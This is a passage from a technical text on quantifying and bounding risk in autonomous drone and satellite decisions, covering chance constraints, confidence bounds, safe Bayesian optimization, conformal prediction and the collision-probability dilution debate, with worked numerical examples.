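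One of their two examples is a small eight-rotor drone that can fly for about 15 minutes. The predicted probability that its battery is empty passes 80% at about 800 seconds, and they call it risky to approve any longer trajectory. This limit is very lenient, since a drone that flew for 800 seconds would run out of power on four flights in five. If the time until the battery runs out were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, a 1% limit would end the flight at about 610 seconds.

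In the other example, the drone extrapolates the path of a moving obstacle from its estimated speed. The probability of coming too close passes 80% at about 520 seconds, which leaves roughly 100 seconds to change course. The probability then falls as the paths separate and rises again when the drone turns back toward the obstacle.

If the probability of being too close peaks twice during a flight, the probability of coming too close at some point in the flight can be higher than either peak. If the peaks were 0.6% and 0.7%, each would be under a 1% limit, but the risk from those two moments alone could be as high as 1.3%. The battery curve doesn't have this problem because an empty battery stays empty, so the value at the end of the flight already covers all earlier moments.

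To apply a mission limit in flight, the drone also has to track the risk it has already taken. Suppose the limit is 1%, the first half of the route used 0.4%, finishing would add 0.8% and flying home would add 0.2%. Only 0.6% remains, so the drone should abort. If the planner instead allowed a new 1% every time it replanned, a drone that used the full allowance ten times would have a 9.6% chance of failing.

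This accounting can make two identical drones in the same place act differently. A second drone that got there by a safer route, using only 0.1%, would have 0.9% left and could finish the mission. A planner that minimizes expected loss would give both drones the same instruction, because the risk they have survived no longer affects what can happen to them.

### Estimating risk from simulated flights

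The margin formula needs a Gaussian error of known size. When a drone inspects the underside of a bridge, the bridge blocks satellite signals and the position error depends on the path. Alpert, Solovey and colleagues (2023), in *Inspection planning under execution uncertainty*, estimate the risk by simulation instead. Their planner draws a set of possible errors, such as sensor biases and wind disturbances, and simulates each candidate path once with each draw. It estimates the collision probability as the share of simulated flights that hit something, and the chance of inspecting a given point as the share in which the camera sees it.

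The planner discards paths whose estimated collision probability exceeds the user's limit. Among the rest, it looks for the path that covers the most points, breaking ties by choosing the shortest. Simulated flights can capture an error that persists throughout the flight, whereas the union bound can only guard against it. However, the search combines each new stretch with the path before it as if collisions on the two were independent, so it loses some of this advantage.

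Alpert and colleagues first tested the planner in two dimensions, with 27 points to inspect and 10 obstacles, and evaluated each chosen path in 10,000 further simulations. A planner that ignored position errors flew straight past the points, collided in 47% of flights and covered 69% of the points. With at least 100 samples, the new planner had no collisions and covered at least 99%, although its path was longer because it returned to several viewpoints. A simpler planner that penalized uncertain stretches of the route also had no collisions, and covered 96%. The new planner covered more points because it estimated the chance of seeing each one and chose its path to raise that chance. Alpert and colleagues also report better coverage and fewer collisions in simulated bridge inspections.

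Choosing a path by its simulated results makes the path look safer than it is. Suppose a planner compares 50 paths, each with a true collision probability of 3%, using 100 independent simulations per path. Any one path has only a 5% chance of showing no collisions, but there is a 91% chance that at least one of the 50 will. The planner will prefer that path and report a risk of zero. Alpert and colleagues warn of this bias, and their statistical guarantees apply only if the user simulates the chosen path again with new samples or corrects for the number of paths compared.

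### Planning with several possible threat models

Simulation assumes a known model of how errors and threats behave, even though the outcome of a given flight is uncertain. A robust planner instead keeps a set of possible models and chooses the action with the best worst-case result across them. This protects the drone if an unlikely model is true, but a model that the evidence has almost ruled out can still determine the plan.

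Choi and Li (2025), in *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions*, shrink the set of possible threat models during the flight. Their simulated aircraft moves between places to gather information, and an unknown threat at each place may detect it. The aircraft starts with a short list of threat models and treats them as equally likely. After each observation, it uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about that place. The planner then removes any model whose posterior probability has fallen below a fixed threshold, or keeps only the most probable model if its posterior is high enough.

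The survey drone could use the same method to decide whether to cross a mountain pass. Suppose it has three models of the wind there. Crossing has a loss of 2 in light wind, 6 in gusty wind and 30 in severe turbulence, while going around has a loss of 8. The models have priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively, and the probability of a calm reading on the approach is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 under each in turn. The planner removes a model when its posterior probability falls below 0.01.

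| Calm readings | Light | Gusty | Severe | Worst loss from crossing | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 30 | go around |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 30 | go around |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.005 | 6, with "severe" removed | cross |

A planner that minimized expected loss would have crossed from the start, since the expected loss is 6 even before the first reading. A planner that used only the most probable model would also have crossed from the start.

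Choi and Li's method guarantees that the true expected reward is at least the worst-case figure used for planning, provided that the true model for every place is still in its set. The guarantee can fail if the planner removes a true model, and the planner never restores a model it has removed. If it settled on one model at each of 12 places with a posterior of exactly 0.95, and those beliefs were calibrated and independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one was wrong. The guarantee also does not cap the probability of detection, because it covers expected reward, in which detection is one of several penalties.

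In simulations, Choi and Li compared this planner with one that never shrank its set and one that always used the most probable model. The adaptive planner had the highest total reward. It gathered somewhat less information than the best-guess planner but was detected less often. The planner with the fixed set gathered little information and was detected more often than the adaptive one, because it never learned which way of observing was safe at each place. The adaptive planner's advantage in detections was smaller when the threat models were harder to tell apart.

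These results are good evidence for shrinking the set when the list of models is right. The true threat was on the list in every simulation and never changed its behavior, so the tests do not cover a threat that nobody anticipated.

### When a limit or a price gives a bad answer

A hard limit can give a bad answer when a plan falls just on one side of it. Suppose the survey drone can choose among three routes:

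| Route | Flight time | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 minutes | 0.1% |
| B | 50 minutes | 0.9% |
| C | 20 minutes | 1.1% |

With a 1% limit on crash risk, the drone takes route B, the fastest one allowed. But B saves only 10 minutes over A for nine times the risk, while C would save another 30 minutes for slightly more risk. A planner that counted a crash as a fixed number of lost minutes would never choose B, because it would choose C if that number were below 4,000 and A if it were above.

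A limit also treats all the failures it covers alike. Crossing the edge of a no-fly zone by a meter counts as much as flying into its center, unless the operator sets separate limits. If a motor fault raises the risk of every available action above a 1% limit, the drone has no permitted plan. A limit of zero rules out every plan even before takeoff, because a Gaussian position error gives every route some chance of failure. The drone therefore needs a fallback rule, such as choosing the action with the lowest probability of failure.

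Minimizing expected cost always produces a choice, but the choice is bad when failure is given the wrong weight or when the people who bear the risk are not the ones who gain. If a failure counts as 3,000 minutes, the drone would take route C. This may be reasonable if only the drone is at risk. If a failure would mean a crash on a village, saving the operator 30 minutes is a poor reason to exceed a limit set to protect the people there.

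A planner can combine the two methods by minimizing expected cost among the plans that meet the limit, with a penalty for the remaining risk. With a penalty of 4,500 minutes per crash, it would choose route A, whereas the limit alone leads to B. One established version is the constrained Markov decision process, which minimizes one expected cost while capping another. Ono and colleagues object that this caps only an average rather than the probability of failure. Their objection does not apply if the capped cost is one for a mission that fails and zero for a mission that succeeds, because its expected value is then the probability of failure. Either way, the planner still needs the computed probability to be reliable.

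## Upper and lower confidence bounds as risk signals

Suppose an operator will approve a new survey drone only if it fails on fewer than 5% of its flights, and the drone has completed 20 test flights without a failure. Even a drone that fails on 10% of its flights has a 12% chance of completing 20 without a failure, so this record could be luck. The operator can account for this with an upper risk bound, a value that the true failure rate is below with a stated posterior probability, here 95%.

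With a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, n flights without a failure give

mean risk = 1 / (n + 2)

95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1))

The last row of the table uses the same prior but includes failures.

| Flights | Failures | Mean risk | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 4.5% | 13% |
| 58 | 0 | 1.7% | 4.95% |
| 200 | 0 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 200 | 18 | 9.4% | 13% |

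The mean is already below the 5% limit after 20 clean flights, while the upper bound takes 58. An operator who only wants to minimize expected losses can use the mean. The gap between the two shows how much the estimate could still change with more testing, which matters when a few dozen more flights cost much less than a bad approval.

The first and last rows have the same bound, but the drone with 20 clean flights needs more tests and the one with 18 failures needs repairs. A high bound can come from a high risk of failure or from too little data, so the operator should also look at the mean.

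The bound also depends on the prior. If the operator counted 100 failure-free flights by an older model as equally good evidence, the bound after the 20 test flights would be 2.4% instead of 13%. Counting them equally is justified only if the new model fails as often as the old one.

The formulas also assume that every flight has the same failure rate and that flights fail independently once that rate is fixed. Suppose the 200 clean flights took place over 20 days, ten per day, and weather or a shared battery fault would have made all of a day's flights succeed or fail together. They then count as only 20 independent flights, and the bound rises back to 13%. If all the days were calm, the flights do not bound the failure rate in strong wind.

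The same caution applies to simulations. Li and colleagues added an extra check to their search drone, which cut false confirmations to 0 in 128 runs with a faulty sensor. They give an upper limit of 2.841% for the true rate. The formula above gives 2.3% because its convention is slightly less strict.

### Bounds on a whole curve

A drone's performance often depends on a setting such as a controller gain, which determines how strongly the drone corrects a position error. Testers can try only a few gains, but a Gaussian process lets them draw conclusions about the others. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions in which the values at any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Its kernel, k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. This covariance usually falls as the distance between x and x′ grows, so the kernel expresses how smooth the engineer expects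 the function to be.

After some tests with results y, the posterior at a setting x has mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x):

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here k(x) holds the covariances between x and the tested settings, K holds those among the tested settings, and s² is the noise variance. The lower and upper bounds are μ(x) − βσ(x) and μ(x) + βσ(x), where β is a multiplier such as 2. The variance formula does not include the test results y, so with a fixed kernel, a surprising result moves the bounds up or down but does not widen them.

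Suppose testers score the survey drone's flying so that anything below 0 is unsafe. Before any test, the score at each gain has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The current gain scores 2.0, with negligible noise. The correlation between neighboring gains is 0.9, and it falls off with distance according to a standard kernel. The bounds for β = 2 are:

| Steps from the tested gain | Correlation | Mean | Lower bound | Upper bound |
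|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.93 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 1.31 | −0.20 | 2.82 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.77 | −1.07 | 2.62 |

An engineer looking for the best gain would next test the setting with the highest upper bound, which is two steps away. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) analyzes this rule. Always choosing the highest mean tends to get stuck at a poor local peak, while always choosing the most uncertain setting wastes tests on settings unlikely to be good. The upper bound is high if either the mean or the uncertainty is high. A disappointing result lowers the bound around the tested setting, so the next test goes elsewhere.

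Srinivas and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the average shortfall from the best possible score shrinks toward zero for many common kernels. The proof requires the function either to be a random draw from the assumed Gaussian process or to have limited complexity, as measured by the kernel. Planners use the same idea to choose where drones should fly. Vivaldini and colleagues describe a system that maps disease in eucalyptus plantations and sends the drone toward areas where the map is still uncertain.

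Testing an optimistic guess is harmless in a simulator but could crash a real drone. For safety, the drone should use the pessimistic bound, which is the lower bound on a score and the upper bound on a risk. In the table, only the gain one step away has a lower bound above 0, so it is the only new gain the drone may try. If it scores 2.1, the lower bound for the gain two steps away rises from −0.20 to 1.29, and the drone may try that gain too.

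### Tuning a quadrotor safely

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduces SafeOpt, an algorithm that uses confidence bounds to choose which settings to test, and tries it on movie recommendation and therapeutic spinal cord stimulation. SafeOpt starts from at least one setting known to be safe. In each round, it finds the settings whose lower confidence bounds are above the safety threshold. It then narrows these to settings that might be the best or might show that others are safe, and tests the one with the widest confidence interval.

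In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) applied a modified version of the algorithm to a real drone, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 flying under an overhead motion-capture system. The algorithm tuned two gains that controlled the drone's position along one axis. In each five-second experiment, the drone had to move one meter. The 10,000 possible pairs of gains included some that were certain to cause a crash. The starting pair was stable but performed poorly.

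The group used β = 2 and assumed that small changes in the gains could greatly change performance. This makes the method more cautious but requires more experiments. After 30 experiments, the algorithm had found a pair of gains that gave a smooth, fast response, and it had tried no pair that performed below the safety threshold. The group points out that ordinary Bayesian optimization would have begun with a pair that made the drone unstable.

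The threshold was a performance score, used as a proxy for stability. Berkenkamp and colleagues argue that an unstable drone will usually score badly if the experiment runs long enough. This is reasonable for a short indoor maneuver, but a controller that scores well there could still fail in gusts the test didn't include.

### When the safety guarantee fails

SafeOpt comes with a proof that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it will never try an unsafe setting. The engineer chooses δ, for example 0.01. The proof has several conditions:

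- The starting settings really are safe.
- The kernel suits the true function, and the engineer knows an upper limit on the function's norm, which measures how strongly the function varies relative to what the kernel leads one to expect.
- The engineer knows a limit on how widely the measurement noise can spread.
- The multiplier β comes from a formula based on these quantities, so that the bounds hold at all settings and in all rounds at once.

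The original algorithm also needs a limit on how steeply the function can change. It assumes the function stays the same during tuning, which may not be true if the drone's battery ages or its payload changes.

A multiplier of 2 does not meet the last condition. For a single setting, a Gaussian value falls more than two standard deviations below its mean only about 2% of the time, but the algorithm relies on thousands of bounds at once. For a function drawn from the prior, the theorem by Srinivas and colleagues uses a multiplier of √(2 ln(N t² π² / 6δ)), where N is the number of settings and t is the round. With 10,000 settings and δ = 0.01, the multiplier is about 6.5 in round 30. In the worked example, this would put even the nearest gain's lower bound at about −1, so the drone could not try anything new.

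This explains why engineers choose smaller multipliers. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reports that most practical applications still use a constant such as 2 or 3, and that this often invalidates the guarantee but may still produce usefully cautious behavior.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tested this shortcut in 10,000 simulated runs of SafeOpt on one artificial function, each from a random safe starting point. SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 runs with β = 2, and in none with the proper formula, the correct norm and δ = 0.01. With the same formula but too small a norm, it did so in 1,338 runs, although the stated limit was 1%.

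These figures show that a single successful demonstration proves little. A method that was unsafe in 29% of runs would still have a 71% chance of completing any one run without a violation. The figures don't give the failure rate for real drones, because results vary greatly from one function to another. In a related test of 100 functions, with 10,000 data sets for each, the β = 2 bounds missed part of the function in an average of 2,727 data sets per function, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

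The norm is harder to deal with than the multiplier. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) argues that engineers currently cannot derive a reliable limit on the norm from what they normally know about a machine. Choosing a very large limit for safety can make the confidence bounds so wide that the algorithm never leaves its starting point.

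Their alternative uses only a limit L on the function's slope and a limit E on the noise. If a tested setting scored y, another setting at distance d is safe when

y − E − L × d ≥ h

where h is the safety threshold. Suppose a gain scores 2.0, the noise is never more than 0.2, and the score can't change by more than 1.5 per step. The score one step away is then at least 0.3, which is safe if h is 0. Two steps away it could be as low as −1.2. This guarantee is certain if both limits are right, and it doesn't depend on β. A slope limit is easier to relate to a physical machine than a norm, but *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that estimating it is about as difficult. That paper instead estimates the norm from data and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. The problem has not gone away, since *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models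 via scenario programming* (2025) still assumes a known norm.

### Bounds from past errors

Conformal prediction sets a bound from a predictor's past errors, without assuming that the errors are Gaussian or that a function is smooth. Suppose the survey drone predicts how many minutes of battery the flight home will use, and the operator has records of 39 earlier flights that played no part in building the predictor. To get a 95% upper bound, the operator

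1. subtracts the predicted time from the actual time for each flight,
2. sorts the 39 errors from smallest to largest,
3. takes the error at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of flights, α is the permitted miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up, and
4. adds that error to the new prediction.

Here the rank is 40 × 0.95 = 38, so the operator uses the second-largest error. If that error was 3 minutes and the new prediction is 9 minutes, the drone should keep 12 minutes in reserve.

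The method works if the old and new flights are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new error is then equally likely to have any of the 40 ranks, so it has a probability of at most 2 in 40 of exceeding the 38th smallest old error. This guarantee holds even if the predictor is poor, but the bounds will be wide.

A strict bound is impossible with too few cases. A bound with a 2.5% miss rate requires at least 39. When Li and colleagues tried to compute one from 32 cases, the required rank was 33, which exceeded the number of cases, so their method gave no finite bound and certified no decision.

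The guarantee is an average over all flights, so it can hide poor coverage in the conditions that matter most. If a fifth of flights are in gusty air, the bound could hold on 99% of calm flights and only 79% of gusty ones and still reach 95% overall. The guarantee can also fail if the season changes or a new battery is fitted, because the old errors no longer represent the new ones. For safe tuning, *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) uses an online version that adjusts the bounds as results come in. It does so because of the same difficulty of choosing a norm.

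Comparing many predictions also raises the chance that at least one interval is wrong. If a drone compares 48 possible viewpoints, each with its own 97.5% interval, and the misses are independent, that chance is 70%. The remedy is to set the bound using only the largest error across all the viewpoints in each past decision. The resulting intervals are wider, but they all hold at once at the stated 97.5% rate.

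### AeroBelief: confirming a target

AeroBelief, the search system by Li and colleagues, uses a threshold to decide whether it has found a target and separate bounds to decide where to fly next. The detection decision depends on the drone's belief over the map, which the drone updates using Bayes' rule after each image.

The drone confirms a target only if the current reading is positive, the area in view holds at least 95% of the posterior probability, and two positive readings have covered the most probable cell. The table compares this rule with stopping at the first alarm in the same 4,320 simulated searches.

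| Stopping rule | True confirmations | False confirmations | No confirmation | Mean observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm | 2,733 | 1,314 (30.42%) | 273 | 17.77 |
| 95% belief and two positives | 3,629 | 29 (0.67%) | 662 | 25.61 |

The stricter rule left more searches without an answer but found more real targets, because a false alarm no longer ended the search. These conditions favored a belief threshold, since the drone knew the detector's true error rates. The earlier tests with forced alarms showed that a belief of 95% is much less reliable when the readings share an error that the model leaves out.

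### AeroBelief: choosing the next move

AeroBelief decides where to fly by scoring the viewpoints it could reach within a few moves. A small, fast model estimates every score. A slower reference model computes the scores the system treats as correct, but in the main tests the drone could use it for only six viewpoints per decision. Conformal prediction sets bounds on the remaining scores.

Several viewpoints may begin with the same move, so the system compares moves instead of viewpoints. The lower bound for a move is the highest lower bound among its viewpoints, and its upper bound is the highest upper bound among them. The strict version of the rule commits to a move only if

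lower bound of that move > upper bound of every other move

with an optional margin. If the bounds still overlap after six queries, it declines to choose.

Suppose flying north leads to two viewpoints, with score intervals of 5 to 9 and 6 to 8, and flying east leads to one, with an interval of 4 to 7. North's lower bound of 6 is below east's upper bound of 7, so the rule doesn't yet allow the drone to commit to north. The drone queries the eastern viewpoint and gets a score of 5. If the intervals are right, north is now certain to be better, and the drone can head there without knowing which northern viewpoint is best.

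The certificate fails if an interval misses the true reference score. In simulated flights with the original intervals, 33 of 2,309 moves chosen this way differed from the reference model's best move. In all 33 cases, at least one interval had missed. When Li and colleagues replayed the same decisions with wider intervals, none of the 1,446 moves differed, but the system needed 2.86 times as many queries.

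Those 1,446 moves came from only 20 simulated worlds. If each world counts as one test, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a new world produces a disagreement is 13%, the same as for the drone with 20 clean flights. If the moves were independent, the formula for clean flights would give an upper bound of 0.2% on the rate of disagreement per move.

Certificate availability is the share of decisions in which the rule can commit within its budget. Li and colleagues raised it from 36.25% to 54.69% in a replay of 320 recorded decisions. The methods behind both figures first queried the viewpoint that the fast model rated highest, which corrected any error common to all the viewpoints. The better method also scaled the width of the intervals to the size of the fast model's outputs. All the certified moves agreed with the reference model, but 145 of the 320 decisions remained unresolved. Allowing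 24 queries instead of six cut the number of unresolved decisions to 70.

A drone that stops whenever it lacks a certificate completes few missions. In a separate test of 2,160 simulated searches, drones following this strict rule completed 450 with six queries per decision, while drones that scored every viewpoint with the reference model completed 1,753.

AeroBelief's main controller is therefore less strict. It can accept a move while the bounds still overlap if the move passes a set of checks called the Guard. Otherwise, it falls back on a simpler geometric rule. In three-dimensional simulations with 240 starts per method, it completed 75.42% of tasks, compared with 73.33% for scoring every viewpoint and 65.83% for the geometric rule alone. The gain over the geometric rule is fairly well supported, with a 95% interval of 2 to 17 percentage points. The difference from scoring every viewpoint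 could be due to chance, but the controller used 91.81% fewer queries. These completion rates measure the whole controller, so they do not show that certified moves are safer or more successful.

### A certificate about a score

An AeroBelief certificate means that one move has the highest reference score if the intervals are right. It does not mean that the move is safe or even that it will give a good view. Li and colleagues checked the reference model's visibility predictions against rendered images from the simulator, using the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The reference model scored 0.0297, which is worse than the 0.0172 from always predicting that the target would not be visible.

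In an earlier set of simulations, relying too heavily on such a score could lead to collisions and unfinished flights. One version that used the reference model without the Guard collided in 19 of 240 planned flights and completed 60. Another version, which scored every viewpoint and used the Guard, had no collisions and completed 202.

The tests with real images did not assess physical safety either. Li and colleagues replayed 2,685 photographs from seven flights by a DJI Mavic 3M, using the belief map to choose which images to process. The system confirmed all eight targets from 422 images, compared with 1,762 when it processed every image until confirmation. The routes were already fixed, so AeroBelief made no decision that could have put the aircraft at risk.

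## When noisier data make the computed risk smaller

An upper risk bound normally rises as the data get worse. The computed probability of a collision can fall instead.

Suppose another aircraft is approaching the survey drone, and the two will collide if they pass within R = 10 m of each other. Seen along the direction of approach, the other aircraft will cross a flat plane around the drone at some point, and a collision means that this point lies inside a circle with a radius of 10 m. The drone's estimate of the point has a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ in each direction. If the prior treats all points as equally likely and the estimated miss distance is zero, the posterior is

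P(collision) = 1 − exp(−R² / 2σ²)

The last column of the table gives the same probability for an estimated miss of 50 m.

| Position error σ | Estimated miss 0 m | Estimated miss 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.86 | almost 0 |
| 16 m | 0.18 | 0.002 |
| 35 m | 0.04 | 0.015 |
| 50 m | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| 500 m | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

At any σ, the drone computes the highest collision probability when its estimate of the miss distance is zero. An alarm set at 1% therefore can't sound once σ exceeds about 70 m, even if the aircraft are on a collision course.

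Aerospace researchers call this fall probability dilution. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, started a long dispute by arguing that it makes collision probability an unsafe measure of risk for satellites. The NASA group that monitors close approaches between satellites and other objects treated a probability above 0.00044 as high risk. If the position error is 10 times the combined radius of the two objects, this threshold catches 91.2% of real head-on collision courses. At 20 times the radius it catches 64.8%, and beyond about 34 times it catches none. For a combined radius of 5 m, it catches none once the error exceeds about 170 m, and errors of hundreds of meters are usual.

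Because of dilution, a rising probability does not necessarily mean that a collision is coming. In the last column, the probability climbs from 0.0002 to 0.015 as the error shrinks from 500 m to 35 m, then falls to almost nothing as it shrinks further. Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, cite the asteroid 2024 YR4 as a recent example.

### Bounded and unbounded danger

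More noise spreads the same total probability over a wider area. The collision circle stays the same size, so the probability inside it eventually shrinks. The same happens with any danger region of limited size.

A straight geofence, a virtual border that the drone must not cross, behaves differently because everything on the far side is forbidden. If the drone estimates that it is 50 m inside the border, the probability that it has already crossed is 0.0009 at σ = 16 m, 0.16 at 50 m and 0.46 at 500 m. This probability approaches 0.5 as σ grows further, and an alarm set at 1% sounds once σ exceeds about 21 m. A circular no-fly zone around a mast is bounded, so enough noise makes the computed risk smaller again. If a fence encloses the drone on all sides, the safe area is bounded instead, and increasing noise pushes the computed risk toward 1.

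Dilution makes sense when the objects' paths actually vary. Balch and colleagues give the example of two satellites that are certain to collide until one fires a badly controlled thruster in a random direction. The stronger the random push, the more likely they are to miss. Gusts can likewise push two drones off a collision course, but a worse sensor doesn't move either aircraft. The formula gives the same answer for gusts and sensor error because both enter it only through σ.

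### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues trace the problem to the rule that the probabilities of collision and no collision must add up to 1. At σ = 50 m, the computed probability of no collision will be at least 98%, whatever the drone measures.

Their theorem generalizes this. Take any true value of an unknown quantity, any small number α and any p below 1. There is then a false statement about the quantity that will receive a posterior probability of at least 1 − α in at least a share p of repeated data sets. The proof takes four steps:

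1. Find a height η that the peak of the posterior density stays below in at least a share p of data sets.
2. Draw a region around the true value with an area of α/η.
3. The posterior probability of this region is at most its area times the height, which is α.
4. The statement "the true value lies outside this region" is false, yet it receives at least 1 − α.

For the drone at σ = 50 m, the probability density never exceeds 1/(2πσ²), or about 0.000064 per square meter. The collision circle covers 314 square meters, so the computed probability of a collision can't exceed 0.02. If the aircraft are on a head-on course, the circle is the region in step 2 and "no collision" is the false statement.

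The theorem proves less than its name suggests, because the region in the proof is chosen with knowledge of the true value. Someone who knows nothing about a raffle is right to be almost certain that any given ticket will lose, even the one that wins. Balch and colleagues accept that nobody would seek out such a region on purpose. They reply that in collision avoidance the region is fixed in advance, so engineers have to check how badly the problem affects their own question.

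Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, later found the more extreme cases in nonlinear combinations of several unknowns, such as a ratio or a product, which gives some idea of which questions to check. A miss distance is also a nonlinear combination, the square root of a sum of squares. As Carpenter and colleagues point out, noise lengthens the measured distance on average, because errors in any direction move a true miss of zero outward. At σ = 50 m, the typical (root-mean-square) measured distance on a perfect collision course is 71 m.

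Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, proves that the problem affects claims that the true value lies outside a convex region, such as a circle, when it is actually on the edge. If the true miss distance equals σ, for example, the flat-prior posterior always gives a probability above 0.6 that the distance is larger. A straight border doesn't have this problem. If a drone is exactly on a straight geofence, the computed probability that it has crossed is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so it falls below 1% in 1% of cases at every noise level.

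### Acting on overlapping regions

Balch and colleagues propose avoiding the other object unless the data rule out a collision. They draw a confidence region around each satellite's estimated position, sized to contain the true position at a stated rate. The operator maneuvers if the two regions overlap after allowing for the satellites' size. If the regions extend four standard deviations, each contains the true position about 99.9% of the time. Both do so at least 99.77% of the time, however the errors are related, so the collision rate is at most 0.227%.

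For the survey drone, a single region around the estimated passing point is enough. A 99% region is a circle of radius σ × √(−2 ln 0.01), or 3.03σ. The drone gives way if this circle touches the collision circle, which happens when the estimated miss distance is below 3.03σ + 10 m. This threshold is 25 m at σ = 5 m, 162 m at 50 m and about 1,530 m at 500 m. If the Gaussian error model is right, the drone will fail to give way on at most 1% of real collision courses at any noise level.

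The theorem does not apply to this rule because the rule leaves some belief unassigned, as evidential networks do. An overlap therefore means only that a collision is still plausible. Balch and colleagues recommend collecting more data, if there is time, before deciding to maneuver.

### Confidence distributions

In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) propose a remedy that still gives a number between 0 and 1. They define the "confidence" in a collision as the fraction of repeated measurements that would give a distance at least as large as the one observed if the true distance were exactly R. Repeating the calculation for every possible true distance gives a confidence distribution.

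The test used two satellites that barely collide, with a combined radius of 2.00 and a true distance of 1.99, and 100,000 simulated measurements at each noise level. The flat-prior posterior probability of a safe pass kept rising as the noise increased. The confidence distribution gave a safe pass more than 95% confidence in only about 5% of the data sets, whatever the noise.

In one case the measured distance was 5.00 and σ was 2.5. The confidence in a collision was 0.222, while the posterior probability was about 0.05. The 90% credible interval for the distance, 2.01 to 9.57, narrowly excluded the true distance, but the confidence interval, 0 to 8.63, included it.

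Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, reply that this method can also produce false confidence. When the true distance was 2, it tended to give high confidence to the false claim that the distance was at most 1.5 or at least 2.5. They concede that the method is reliable for the one-sided claim that the distance is below R, which is all a satellite operator needs. A drone that must stay between 1.5 and 2.5 m from a power line would need the two-sided claim.

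*Overcoming Dilution of Collision Probability in Satellite Conjunction Analysis via Confidence Distribution* (2025) defends the one-sided use. It argues that the method resists dilution because it places a lump of confidence on a distance of exactly zero. With a measured distance of 1, a radius of 2 and σ = 100, the confidence in a collision is 1.000, compared with 0.000 for the flat-prior posterior and 0.016 for a posterior with a more carefully chosen prior.

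That 1.000 is easy to misread as a probability of collision. If the survey drone estimates a miss of 50 m at σ = 500 m, its confidence in a collision is 0.995. This means that such a measurement would be unsurprising on a collision course, not that there is a 99.5% chance of a crash. The measurement would be just as unsurprising on a course that missed by 100 m.

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can answer that collisions are rare, so a drone with almost no information should report a low probability of one. Suppose passing points lie evenly over a square 4 km on each side. About 20 encounters in a million are then collision courses, which gives a prior of 0.00002. An estimated miss distance of zero with σ = 500 m raises this tenfold to 0.0002, which is as much as such a poor measurement can justify.

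The table compares the 1% alarm with the 99% overlap rule over a million such encounters.

| Position error σ | Alarms, 1% rule | Collision courses caught | Alarms, overlap rule | Collision courses caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 85 | almost all 20 | 124 | almost all 20 |
| 50 m | 680 | 10 | 5,100 | almost all 20 |
| 500 m | 0 | 0 | over 400,000 | almost all 20 |

A 1% threshold is right if a collision is 100 times as bad as a maneuver. With that weighting, at σ = 500 m, never maneuvering is as bad as making 2,000 maneuvers, while following the overlap rule is as bad as making more than 400,000. On these figures, an alarm that never sounds is better than the overlap rule.

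If the loss from a collision is instead a million times the loss from a maneuver, the threshold drops to one in a million. The Bayesian drone then gives way whenever the estimated miss distance is below about 1.6 km, which is slightly larger than the distance under the overlap rule. So part of the dispute is about the loss assigned to a collision, and a 1% alarm threshold is far too high when that loss is large.

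The value of better data also depends on the losses. Cutting the error from 500 m to 5 m reduces losses by the equivalent of about 1,900 maneuvers per million encounters at the lower crash loss, and by hundreds of thousands at the higher one.

This defense depends on the prior. Suppose two operators have unknowingly booked the same corridor, so that 10% of encounters are head-on and the rest are spread evenly over the square. An estimate of zero at σ = 500 m then gives a collision probability of 0.53 instead of 0.0002, which sets off the alarm even though the sensor is no better. With no data, the probability would return to 10%. Dilution toward zero comes from a flat prior that gives almost no weight to a collision.

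Even a correct prior guarantees performance only on average. In the evenly spread traffic, the drone's probabilities are calibrated, since about 2 in 10,000 encounters with an estimate near zero at σ = 500 m end in a collision. Yet the 1% alarm misses all 20 real collision courses, and Balch and colleagues judge it by that failure.

Operators can easily confuse the two measures. Carpenter and colleagues simulated 10,000 predictions for objects on a perfect collision course, with σ = 100 m and a radius of 10 m. In 2% of them, the computed probability was below 1 in 10,000, a common threshold for dismissing an encounter. Anyone who took that threshold as the chance of dismissing a real collision would underestimate that chance by a factor of 200.

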